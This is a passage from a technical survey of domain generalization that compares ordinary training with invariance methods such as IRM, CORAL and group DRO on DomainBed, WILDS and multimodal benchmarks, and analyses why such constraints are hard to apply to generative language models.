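|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
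| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

No improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also write that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule, but CORAL beat it by 1.8 points in the middle column. They advised practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

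Most of the gap by which IRM and group DRO trail ERM in the first column comes from DomainNet, where IRM reached 33.9%, group DRO 33.3% and ERM 40.9%. That dataset accounts for 1.0 of IRM's 1.2-point gap and 1.1 of group DRO's 1.8-point gap. Ties with ERM are also less informative than they look, because many of the methods turn into ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero, and a search over settings can always choose settings that amount to ERM.

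The choice of network mattered much more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points across all seven datasets, or by about 5 points excluding the two digit datasets, which used another network throughout.

Better baselines also shrink published gains. On PACS, the best earlier result was 87.8%, from a method called representation self-challenging. In DomainBed, the same method reached 85.2%, slightly below ERM's 85.5%.

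### Choosing the model is part of the method

Selecting a model by validation on the training environments assumes that the test environment resembles them. Leaving out one environment at a time assumes that the test environment comes from the same family as the training environments. Selecting on labelled data from the test environment requires neither assumption, but anyone with such data could train on it.

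Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this last rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid benchmarking method. They limited it to one check of the test accuracy per combination of settings, but even 20 checks changed the results on Colored MNIST. With validation on the training environments, all six methods in the table scored between 51.5% and 52.1%. With the oracle, IRM reached 67.7%, V-REx 67.0% and ERM 57.8%.

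The two-bit example shows why. Suppose the candidates are a model that follows the colour and one that follows the digit. On held-out data from the two training environments, the colour model is right 85% of the time and the digit model 75%. Leaving out one training environment also favours the colour model, which scores 80% in one and 90% in the other. The ranking reverses only in the test environment, where the colour model scores 10% and the digit model 75%. Both legitimate rules therefore choose a penalty weight so small that IRM behaves like ERM. Choosing among 20 models by test accuracy reveals little about the test environment, but that is enough here, because the trainer only needs to learn whether the colour is reliable.

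For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings as incomplete. They also ask researchers to disclose when they have used an oracle. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that test data can influence the results even under DomainBed's standard protocol, through the range of settings researchers choose to search. It recommends evaluating each method on several test environments.

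WILDS instead reserves separate environments for validation. In its tumour dataset, Camelyon17, the model trains on slides from three hospitals, is validated on a fourth and is tested on a fifth. *WILDS* found that this worked at least as well as validating on the training environments, the opposite of the DomainBed result, and suggests that its larger number of environments may be one reason. However, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) found essentially no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital.

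### Real shifts: WILDS

The ten WILDS datasets come from applications where a change of hospital, camera, country or user lowers accuracy in practice. At the training hospitals, for example, ERM is right about 93.2% of new Camelyon17 slides, compared with 70.3% at the test hospital. These are the test scores on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
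| Camera traps | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides | Accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | Accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | Average precision | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Online comments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Product reviews | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

(Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, however rare. The measure for reviews is the accuracy that 90% of reviewers exceed.)

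CORAL beat ERM on the camera traps and the comments, while IRM and group DRO beat ERM only on the comments. The differences on the tumour slides mean little, because repeated runs of the same method varied by 6 to 8 points.

The comments are from CivilComments, where the aim is to do well on every demographic group and all the groups appear in training. Group DRO was designed for this problem. The WILDS implementations of CORAL and IRM draw examples from the minority group more often, and their developers attribute the two methods' gains on this dataset to that sampling rather than to invariance. Even group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2% on the same comments.

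The first round of WILDS may have put DANN and CORAL at a disadvantage, because they were designed for domain adaptation and it lacked the unlabelled data they were meant to use. The extension by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data for eight of the datasets. Many of the methods they tested still did no better than ordinary supervised training, and the only clear successes were on the tumour slides and on satellite images of land use. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Sentences and molecules are harder to alter without changing their labels. On the text datasets, continuing to pretrain the language model on unlabelled text did not help.

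### Too few environments

Researchers disagree about why ERM is so hard to beat. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that theoretical guarantees usually assume a large or very diverse set of training environments, or some knowledge of the target. DomainBed's models train on only two to five environments. The theorems against IRM support this explanation, since they show that IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features.

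But the three special methods can do worse than ERM even with many training environments. All three did much worse on the WILDS molecules, which have tens of thousands of training environments, most of them too small to compare reliably. On the reviews, which come from more than a thousand training reviewers, they scored 0.5 to 1.4 points below ERM.

### Penalties that are too strong

A strong penalty can prevent a network from learning the task. Galstyan and colleagues saw this with a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly the features depend on the environment. Beyond a certain weight, the features collapsed and the error rose on the training environments too. IRM's scores on the WILDS camera traps and cell images may have a similar cause. IRM with a penalty weight near zero is close to ERM, yet it scored 8.2 on the cell images and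 ERM scored 29.9, which suggests that even the best weight in the search was too strong.

Underfitting can explain why a method does worse than ERM, but not why it fails to do better. Validation on the training environments rules out models that have not learned the task, so careful tuning should find a penalty weight that does not hurt performance. In DomainBed, tuning brought most methods close to ERM's accuracy but rarely above it.

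### Invariance that stops at the training environments

Perhaps the penalties simply fail to make the features invariant. Galstyan and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to identify the environment from the features. They also divided the error in new environments into four parts:

1. the error that the model already makes in the training environments;
2. the additional error that would remain if someone fitted a new head on labelled data from the new environments;
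3. the further error if a single head had to serve both the training and the new environments;
4. the rest, which arises because training picked the wrong head although a better one existed for the same features.

The paper's version of Colored MNIST gives each digit its own colour, with different random colours in each of five environments. All the methods, including ERM, made the features invariant across the training environments, but the error in the validation environment was usually above 80%. Almost all of that error came from the last two parts of the error decomposition, so the features still separated the digits, but the trained head misclassified them.

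ERM probably achieves invariance because the network memorises which digit goes with each training colour. Its features then encode the digit and nothing about the environment, so an alignment penalty has nothing to correct, even though the network has not learned how to classify digits from the colours of a new environment. The one exception was the HSIC penalty at a weight of about 1, which produced invariance across all the environments, including the new ones, and a test error of 9%, the same as the training error.

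On the tumour slides, the features were about equally invariant across the training hospitals and the validation hospital, but invariance was unrelated to the error there. For the models that did well, the second part of the error was the largest, which means the features separated tumours from healthy tissue less well at the validation hospital than at the training hospitals. This decline appeared at the stage of training when the hospitals became hard to tell apart, but Galstyan and colleagues say it is unclear whether one caused the other.

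### Conditions that the penalties violate

Vuong and colleagues propose a more general account. For one predictor to be optimal in every environment, it must be optimal in each training environment, and its representation must retain all the information about the stable features. They claim that the usual penalties promote invariance but undermine these two conditions. Feature alignment can violate the first condition when class proportions differ between environments, and V-REx can violate it when some environments are harder than others.

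Their clearest evidence for the second condition comes from the information-bottleneck penalty, which limits how much information the features retain. On PACS, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 97.5% when photos were the test environment, and from 82.6% to 44.1% when sketches were. A network trained on photos, paintings and cartoons can use colour and texture, so it can discard some information about shape, but a sketch contains almost nothing except shape.

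The account explains less about the other methods. In Vuong and colleagues' analysis, IRM does not conflict with either condition, yet it averaged 61.6% over five DomainBed datasets, less than DANN (62.6%) or ERM (63.3%). Their own method averaged 64.6%. It aligns features only among examples that get similar predictions from the model, which avoids the problem with class proportions. On VLCS it scored 76.4%, below IRM's 78.5%, although they write that it beat all the baselines on every dataset.

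SWAD, which is unrelated to invariance, gave a larger gain. It averages the network's weights over many steps of otherwise ordinary training, and it reached 66.9%. Adding IRM, V-REx, DANN or class-conditional DANN to SWAD lowered the average by 0.1 to 2.0 points, while adding Vuong and colleagues' method raised it to 67.9%. They attribute SWAD's success to their second condition, arguing that averaged networks retain more varied information.

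### Pretraining

The networks in these comparisons are usually pretrained, and the pretraining data may already include pictures like those in the test environment. In an extreme case from 2025, Zhu and colleagues froze the image encoder of a large CLIP model and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using pooled ERM on three PACS styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy was 98.6%, matching PromptStyler, the best method they found in the literature. The same procedure with a small CLIP model reached 95.0%. In DomainBed, a fully trained ResNet-50 had reached 85.5%.

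CLIP learned from captioned images on the web, where cartoons and sketches are common. Holding out the sketches in PACS therefore removes sketches from the classifier's training data but not from the encoder's, so the score is weak evidence that the model can handle a new style. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends starting from weights pretrained without labels for a more accurate evaluation. That alone does not solve the problem, since the DINOv2 encoders, which were trained without labels or captions, also learned from a very large image collection. The large version of DINOv2 reached 96.1%.

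Pretraining can also help when the pretraining data did not include the test environment. Galstyan and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on everyday photographs from ImageNet and trained only a linear head on the tumour slides. The error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a different network trained from scratch on the slides. With the same frozen features, the error was 7.8% for group DRO, 8.1% for IRM and 7.0% for ERM without weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights). Presumably the frozen features help because training on the slides could not specialise them to the three training hospitals.

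Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for ERM's strength on image benchmarks. A photo, a painting and a sketch of a dog all have the label "dog", so one classifier can be optimal for every style. With a sufficiently flexible model, ERM on the pooled data can then achieve as low an error as a method that also uses the style. This result assumes unlimited data. With limited data, as in the cow pictures, a model trained with ERM can still rely on the background.

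### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training has continued to improve as a baseline. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that reports better DomainBed results for ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ERM, than for any recent special method. Many comparisons still use the old baseline. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares a new method with the 2021 DomainBed scores, including ERM's 85.5% on PACS.

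*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) shows how much a method's lead over ERM can depend on whether both were run in the same study. IB-ERM, which adds the information-bottleneck penalty to ERM, has a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita, 10.3 points above ERM's score in DomainBed. In the 2026 paper's own runs of both methods, IB-ERM reached 50.3% and ERM 49.0%, a lead of 1.3 points. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM was 1.5 points behind ERM.

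Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the question to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ERM, and chose models by validation on the training environments. IRM, CORAL and group DRO were not among the nine, but one method, JAT, uses gradient reversal layers as DANN does. The table shows accuracy when training on several environments:

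| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

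Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for the sentiment task but not for the gains of 8.3 points on motor faults and 5.1 points on kitchen actions. The special methods are inconsistent. MBCD was the best method on kitchen actions but the worst on motor faults, where it scored below ERM. ERM compares well with the other methods, but the last column shows that it has not solved the problem. On motor faults, a model trained on the target environment makes almost no errors, while the best method without target data is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

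### Where group or environment labels help

Special methods have a clearer advantage when the trainer knows which cue is unreliable and has labels for it. Examples include group DRO's 14-point gain on the WILDS comments and the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, although balanced sampling achieves much of the same gain.

Information about the environment can also help when a model makes predictions. Most methods make the same prediction for the same input wherever it comes from. If the correct answer for an input depends on the environment, no such predictor can be right in all of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore study domain-informed ERM (DI-ERM), which trains a predictor f(x, m) on the input x and a description m of its environment. The description could be an annotator's age and background, or a sample of unlabelled data from the same source.

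With unlimited data, the extra input cannot hurt, because the predictor can ignore it. Zhu and colleagues also prove a minimum gain. Suppose that, given x and m, the most likely label is always at least γ more probable than the next, and that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input have different most likely labels with probability at least ε. Then DI-ERM's best achievable error is at least γε/2 below that of pooled ERM. For example, suppose half the annotators label a sentence positive 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A pooled model is wrong half the time, while a model that has each annotator's group as an input is wrong 20% of the time. Here γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 15 points and the actual gain is 30.

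The two-bit example also allows such a gain. Suppose the colour's error rate β is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across environments. The best predictor without information about the environment follows the digit and is right 75% of the time. A predictor that knows β can follow the colour when β is below 0.25, the opposite of the colour when β is above 0.75, and the digit otherwise, which gives an average accuracy of 81%. Unlabelled data is enough to estimate β, because the digit and colour agree in a fraction 0.75 − 0.5β of examples. But the predictor must have trained on environments with both high and low β. If the training environments only have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, no examples show it that the colour's relationship to the label can reverse.

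The experimental gains range from very large to negligible:

| Task | Description of the environment | Pooled ERM | DI-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels from individual annotators | Demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star ratings by new reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small CLIP encoder | Style of the picture | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| PACS, large CLIP encoder | Style of the picture | 98.6% | 98.6% |

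On the sentiment labels, IRM, CORAL and group DRO scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, no better than pooled ERM. This fits the theory, since none of the three uses information about the annotator when predicting. But the size of DI-ERM's gain is surprising, because a demographic profile would have to predict individual judgements very closely to produce it. D3G, an earlier method that uses the same kind of information to weight separate heads, reached only 54.2%. DI-ERM's result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

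The gain on star ratings is smaller and more typical of what a practitioner might expect. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%, and varied by 0.8 points between runs. On PACS, where one classifier can work for all styles, the description helped the smaller encoders by 0.4 to 1.6 points and the larger ones by at most 0.8.

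## Why constraints on internal representations are hard to apply to generative language models

An image classifier makes one prediction from one feature vector, whereas a generative language model makes a new prediction for every word it writes, and each prediction can draw on thousands of internal vectors. Six obstacles make feature alignment and IRM hard to apply to such a model. Some come from published findings, mostly about classifiers, and others follow from short derivations.

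### How a transformer produces text

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, called the hidden state, that every layer recomputes. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position take in information from the states at earlier positions. After the last layer, the vocabulary head turns the hidden state at the current position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

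In training, the model receives a complete reference text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, write the risk in environment e as

Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) = E[Σₜ ℓ(w(Φ(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)), yₜ)],

where x is the prompt, y is the reference response and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The representation Φ is everything below the vocabulary head, and the head is w. On paper, then, IRM carries over directly.

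### No single feature vector

DANN and CORAL compare one vector per example. A 500-token text in a 32-layer model has 16,000 hidden states, and the number varies with the length of the text. The trainer could average the states in one layer or use only the last token's state, but in both cases the architecture still allows the model to carry information about the domain elsewhere.

Matching average hidden states across domains can leave domain information in the individual states. Suppose one dimension of the hidden state is +1 at odd positions and −1 at even positions in legal texts, and the reverse in medical texts. Its average over an even number of tokens is 0 in both domains, so a penalty on the difference between averages is zero, even though the value at any known position identifies the domain. Aligning only the last token of the prompt can also leave domain information available,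 because the next token the model generates can attend to all the earlier positions.

Aligning the states at each position separately does not guarantee that a layer's representation is the same across domains. Suppose the states at two positions are each +1 or -1 with equal probability in both domains, but are always equal in legal texts and always opposite in medical ones. Each position has the same distribution in both domains, yet a later layer that attends to both positions can distinguish the domains perfectly. To remove this difference, a penalty has to compare the joint distribution of all the states in a layer across domains. DANN could approximate this with a domain classifier that reads the whole sequence, such as a second transformer.

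### The number of dimensions

The hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B (2023) have 4,096 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct entries. That is about four times as many as for the 2,048 features that feed the final layer of a ResNet-50. The covariance matrices for all 32 layers have about 269 million distinct entries in total.

CORAL's penalty requires little extra computation but many examples. Adding one token's state to a covariance matrix takes about 17 million multiplications, while running the model on that token takes almost 7 billion. By the same calculation as for 512 features, the noise in the penalty falls to the size of the true covariance matrix only with about 8,200 examples per environment. A batch with 32 texts per domain and one averaged vector per text is far too small. Counting every token separately gives 16,000 states if each text has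 500 tokens, but tokens from the same text share a topic and an author, so they provide much less information than 16,000 independent examples.

Averaging covariances over many batches can reduce the problem. The domain classifier in DANN and the kernel distance in MMD do not use a covariance matrix.

### Alignment conflicts with prediction

The vocabulary head maps the last layer's hidden state directly to the prediction. If these hidden states have the same distribution in two domains, the model's average prediction is also the same in both, even though different kinds of text use different words.

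Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and two equally common domains. The next token is a 90% of the time in the first domain and 10% of the time in the second, and the context reveals the domain but nothing else. An ordinary model predicts a with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and its loss is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). With aligned hidden states, the best the model can do is predict 0.5 everywhere, which gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. When it generates text, it will write a half the time in both domains and so imitate neither.

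The cost has a general lower bound, similar in spirit to the one that Zhao and colleagues proved for classification errors. Let P₁ and P₂ be the token frequencies in two equally common domains, and M their average. Alignment of the final hidden states raises the loss above its lowest possible value by at least

½ KL(P₁ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₂ ‖ M),

where KL(P ‖ Q) is the extra loss from predicting with Q when the true distribution is P. To see why, compare the model's average prediction in each domain with that domain's token frequencies. Averaging over contexts can only make the extra loss look smaller, and since both domains have the same average prediction, M is the best choice for it.

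In the two-token case the bound is 0.368, exactly the increase in loss from 0.325 to 0.693. The bound is much lower when the domains are similar. If a word makes up 6% of one domain and 4% of the other, and all other words have the same relative frequencies in both, the bound is 0.001. For two languages that share no tokens, the bound is 0.693, so the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) at least doubles.

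Matching hidden states separately for each next token, as in class-conditional alignment, does not solve the problem in the two-token case. In that case, the states carry information only about the domain, so matching them among examples followed by the token *a* makes them match for all examples. Moving the penalty to a middle layer does not help either if the penalty aligns the states at all positions jointly, because every later prediction depends only on those states.

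The conflict disappears when both domains require the same answer. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses alignment in such a case. The goal is to correct a fact in a model that reads images and text, and to have the correction hold when a user rephrases the question. The training objective includes an MMD penalty between the last hidden states for the original and rephrased prompts. A second term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated prompts close to what they were before the edit. Rephrasing a question should not change its answer, so the MMD penalty removes little information that the model needs, whereas the same penalty between legal and medical texts, for example, would remove a lot of it.

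### Text reveals its source

IRM avoids that conflict because it only compares feature values that occur in more than one environment. But if a representation identifies the environment, as the one that kept each camera's serial number did, no values are shared and it satisfies IRM's constraint trivially.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that networks can exploit this. They built a three-colour version of Colored MNIST in which the first class makes up 90% of one training domain and 10% of the other. Predicting the class from the domain alone is therefore right 90% of the time in training, while predicting it from the digit's shape is right only 75% of the time. The colours also help to identify the domain. Once colour identified the domain more reliably than shape identified the class, IRM's accuracy in a new domain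 fell sharply. According to their analysis, balancing the classes within each domain does not solve the problem.

That finding concerns coloured digits, but there is good reason to expect the same of text, because small differences between sources add up over a long passage. A word that makes up 6% of one source and 4% of another appears about 60 times in 1,000 tokens of the first and 40 times in 1,000 tokens of the second, and counting it identifies the source about 93% of the time. Real sources differ in thousands of words, as well as in formatting and subject. Training also strongly encourages a language model to recognise the source, because doing so improves its predictions.

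Guo and colleagues' remedy adds class-conditional alignment to IRM, so that features from the same class have to overlap across domains. This greatly improved accuracy on their dataset. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, so the remedy conflicts with prediction again. It has no effect for two languages with no tokens in common, because no class occurs in both.

### A scalar head is only a temperature

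IRMv1, as Arjovsky and colleagues define it, checks whether multiplying all of a model's outputs by a number w slightly different from 1 would lower the risk in any environment. A language model's outputs are its logits, and multiplying them by w is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/w, which makes the model's predictions more or less confident without changing their ranking.

With logits zₖ, probabilities pₖ and correct token y, the derivative in the penalty is

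∂Rₑ/∂w = E[Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y] at w = 1.

The derivative is zero if the correct token's logit equals, on average, the logit expected under the model's own probabilities. The penalty therefore depends on only one number per environment, which measures whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) derives a gradient of this kind in terms of the temperature.

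Full invariance demands much more. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, relate it to calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In their example, a classifier assigns a 90% probability of illness to a group of patients, but 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, so the classifier probably relies on something unstable. They prove that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them. Conversely, suitably adjusting an invariant classifier's outputs calibrates it in every environment without increasing squared error.

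A model can pass the temperature test and fail this one. Suppose there are two possible tokens and two equally common kinds of context, and the model gives token a a probability of 90% in the first kind and 75% in the second:

| Environment | Frequency of a where the model predicts 90% | Frequency of a where the model predicts 75% | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 75% | 0 |
| Second | 85% | 85% | 0 |

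In the first environment the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second, the kind of context has no effect on which token comes next. With two tokens, each kind of context contributes the difference between the logits times the error in the probability. These contributions are 0.05 × ln 9 and −0.10 × ln 3, which cancel exactly because ln 9 is twice ln 3. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in the two-bit problem, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens allows it to happen in many more ways.

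The test can also be too strict. A model that is overconfident by the same amount in every environment counts as invariant, as Yoshida and Naganuma point out, but IRMv1 penalises it until training corrects the temperature.

Wald and colleagues propose directly penalising miscalibration in each environment. They prove that this removes the spurious features for linear classifiers with normally distributed features whose distribution depends on the label, provided that the environments are varied enough and number more than twice the spurious features. They also report better accuracy on unseen environments in four WILDS datasets. A language model would need calibrated probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, including rare tokens with little data in any one environment.

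### Reference text and generated text

All the penalties so far apply to hidden states computed from reference text. In use, the model computes its states from a prompt followed by its own earlier output, so a constraint that holds on the reference texts may fail on the generated ones. If each token has a 1% chance of making the text unlike any of the reference texts, only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of 200-token responses remain similar to the reference texts throughout.

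Ordinary training has the same weakness, but it matters especially for invariance. A single word typical of one domain becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a slight dependence on the domain can grow as the response gets longer.

A trainer could instead compute the penalties on generated text, which would require generating it during training. Feature alignment would work on this text because it needs no labels. IRM and V-REx depend on a loss, and generated text has no correct next token to compute one from, so they would need some way of scoring the finished response, such as a reward model.

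### Invariant language modelling

*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) adapts IRM games to language models. Each environment has its own vocabulary head on a shared body, and the model predicts from the average of the heads' logits. Training cycles through the environments, and each batch of text updates only the body and the head of the environment it came from.

This design avoids several of the obstacles. The heads apply at every position, so the method does not require choosing a feature vector or estimating a covariance matrix. A full head is also a stricter test than a temperature. Peyrard and colleagues continued training two small models, distilBERT and RoBERTa. Both fill in missing words rather than write text from left to right, so the difference between reference and generated text does not arise.

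In one experiment, the environments were clean Wikipedia articles and Wikipedia pages full of HTML code, and the test used clean articles. In another, the models trained on 11 domains of the Pile, a large collection of varied texts, and the test covered both these domains and unseen ones. The perplexities were as follows, with lower values being better:

| Training method | Clean articles, distilBERT | Clean articles, RoBERTa | Pile, training domains, distilBERT | Pile, unseen domains, distilBERT |
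|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.71 | 3.93 | 26.02 | 31.52 |
| One head per environment, not averaged | 4.65 | 3.74 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 4.66 | 3.79 | 22.31 | 32.80 |
| Invariant | 4.43 | 3.66 | 20.25 | 30.32 |

The invariant method did best in every column, but on the Pile its perplexity fell by 22% in the training domains and by only 4% in the unseen ones. A model that gives up unstable cues should lose some accuracy in the training domains and gain in new ones, so this result looks more like a better fit to the training data than like invariance.

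Some of the gain may come from changing the head more slowly. If the heads are linear, averaging the logits of n heads is the same as using one head with their average weights. The gradient for each head is 1/n of the gradient for that averaged head, and changing one head moves the average by only 1/n of the change. Under plain gradient descent, the invariant method is therefore identical to ordinary training on alternating batches with the head's step size divided by n², or by n if all the heads update on every batch. The equivalence is not exact in these experiments, because the heads of distilBERT and RoBERTa contain a non-linear layer and the usual optimisers rescale each head's gradient. An ordinary model with a lower step size for its head would be the natural comparison.

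The calculation also fits another reported observation, that the heads of different domains moved further apart during training. The average can settle at the ordinary solution while each environment's head keeps moving in a different direction, in which case the heads never reach the equilibrium that guarantees invariance.

Peyrard and colleagues also tested whether the method could remove gender bias. One environment was ordinary text and the other was text with all the gendered words swapped. They measured how strongly a model prefers "he" or "she" (or another such pair) for a missing word, on a scale from 0 for no preference to 1 for certainty. The original distilBERT scored 0.39 and RoBERTa 0.46. When the swapped environment was a quarter the size of the other, the scores after training were:

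| Training method | distilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.372 | 0.317 |
| One head per environment, not averaged | 0.363 | 0.308 |
| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 0.322 | 0.291 |
| Invariant | 0.309 | 0.290 |

The method in the third row, which updates all the heads on every batch, also achieves most of the improvement over ordinary training. Both methods with averaged heads train on the two environments equally often despite their unequal sizes, much like balanced sampling. When the environments were the same size, ordinary training scored 0.308 and 0.259, as good as the invariant method or slightly better. Balancing the data therefore works about as well, if enough swapped text is available.

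Peyrard and colleagues trained a multilingual version of RoBERTa with English and Farsi Wikipedia as the two environments, and its perplexity fell from 14.56 to 6.44. They suggest that the model's body may have learned to recognise the two languages and treat them separately, and cite Guo and colleagues for a similar effect. They did not test this explanation, and they compared the result only with the model before training, so ordinary training might have lowered perplexity as much. If they are right, the model satisfied the condition by using the text to tell the environments apart, without finding anything the two languages share.

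### Invariant gradient alignment

In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (June 2026), Cheng, Dai and Sun constrain the training updates instead of the hidden states. They aim to teach LLaMA-2-7B to reason by training it on worked solutions from a stronger model, GPT-4.5, without it picking up habits tied to one subject.

They start from 50,000 problems. GPT-4.5 extracts the logical structure of each and writes four new problems with that structure, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science. After filtering, 39,000 sets of four remain. Each training step has four parts:

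1. Compute the gradient separately for the four versions of a problem.
2. For each entry of the gradient, compute the average and the variance V over the four versions.
3. Multiply the average by exp(−0.5V), which shrinks it where the versions disagree.
4. Convert the result into an update of the adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model.

If a gradient entry is 1 in all four versions, V is 0 and the entry stays at 1. If its values are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is also 1, but V is 4 and the entry shrinks to 0.14.

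The tests came from four benchmarks, and the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. ARB consists of graduate-level problems, and its test included two subjects held out of training, law and biology. LogiQA 2.0 consists of logic questions, and its test used other kinds of text than its training data. For ReClor, which is built from admission tests, the test was the official set of hard problems. Accuracy on these three was:

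| Training method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| All four subjects, plain average of gradients | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Invariant gradient alignment | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the gain of up to 14.3 points over ordinary training, but the fourth row, an ablation, suggests a smaller effect. It uses the same data without the mask and scores about 4 points below the full method. Without the mask, the gradients are simply averaged, which is ordinary training. The fourth row should therefore match the ordinary baseline, which Cheng and colleagues also describe as using the full dataset, yet it scores 8 to 10 points higher. The baseline's scores are close to those of another ablation that uses problems from one subject only (65.8%, 61.9% and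 70.9%). If the fourth row is the right comparison, most of the gain comes from writing each problem in four subjects, and IRM and V-REx did worse than ordinary training.

It is also unclear how the mask could account for the last 4 points. Its strength depends on the absolute size of the gradients, which the published algorithm does not rescale. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has entries of magnitude about 0.00024. Their variance is at most about 0.00000006, so the mask differs from 1 by about 0.00000003. Unless the actual gradients were thousands of times larger, the mask would have had almost no effect.

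Cheng and colleagues use hidden states only for measurement. They average the states of the second-to-last layer over all tokens and compute how much this average varies between the four versions of a problem. The score fell from 0.142 with ordinary training to 0.072 with the plain average and 0.031 with the full method. This is consistent with more similar representations, but averaging over tokens can hide differences at individual positions, and a model could divide the score by four just by halving its hidden states.

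The theoretical guarantee assumes that the loss splits cleanly into a part shared by all subjects and a part specific to each, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely for large language models. The method took 4.6 hours per pass through the data, compared with 2.3 for ordinary training and 3.8 for IRM. The model was trained on GPT-4.5's solutions but scored on its own, so the results suggest that gains from training on reference text can carry over to generated text, whatever caused them.

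### IRM as an interpretation

Some recent work uses IRM to explain a result without imposing its constraint. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions written by another model, Qwen3-8B, and compared the effects of training on correct and incorrect solutions. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, both kinds of solution led to an average accuracy of 53.5% on mathematical tests. On general reasoning tests, the model trained on incorrect solutions reached 66.2%, compared with 51.4% for the one trained on correct solutions.

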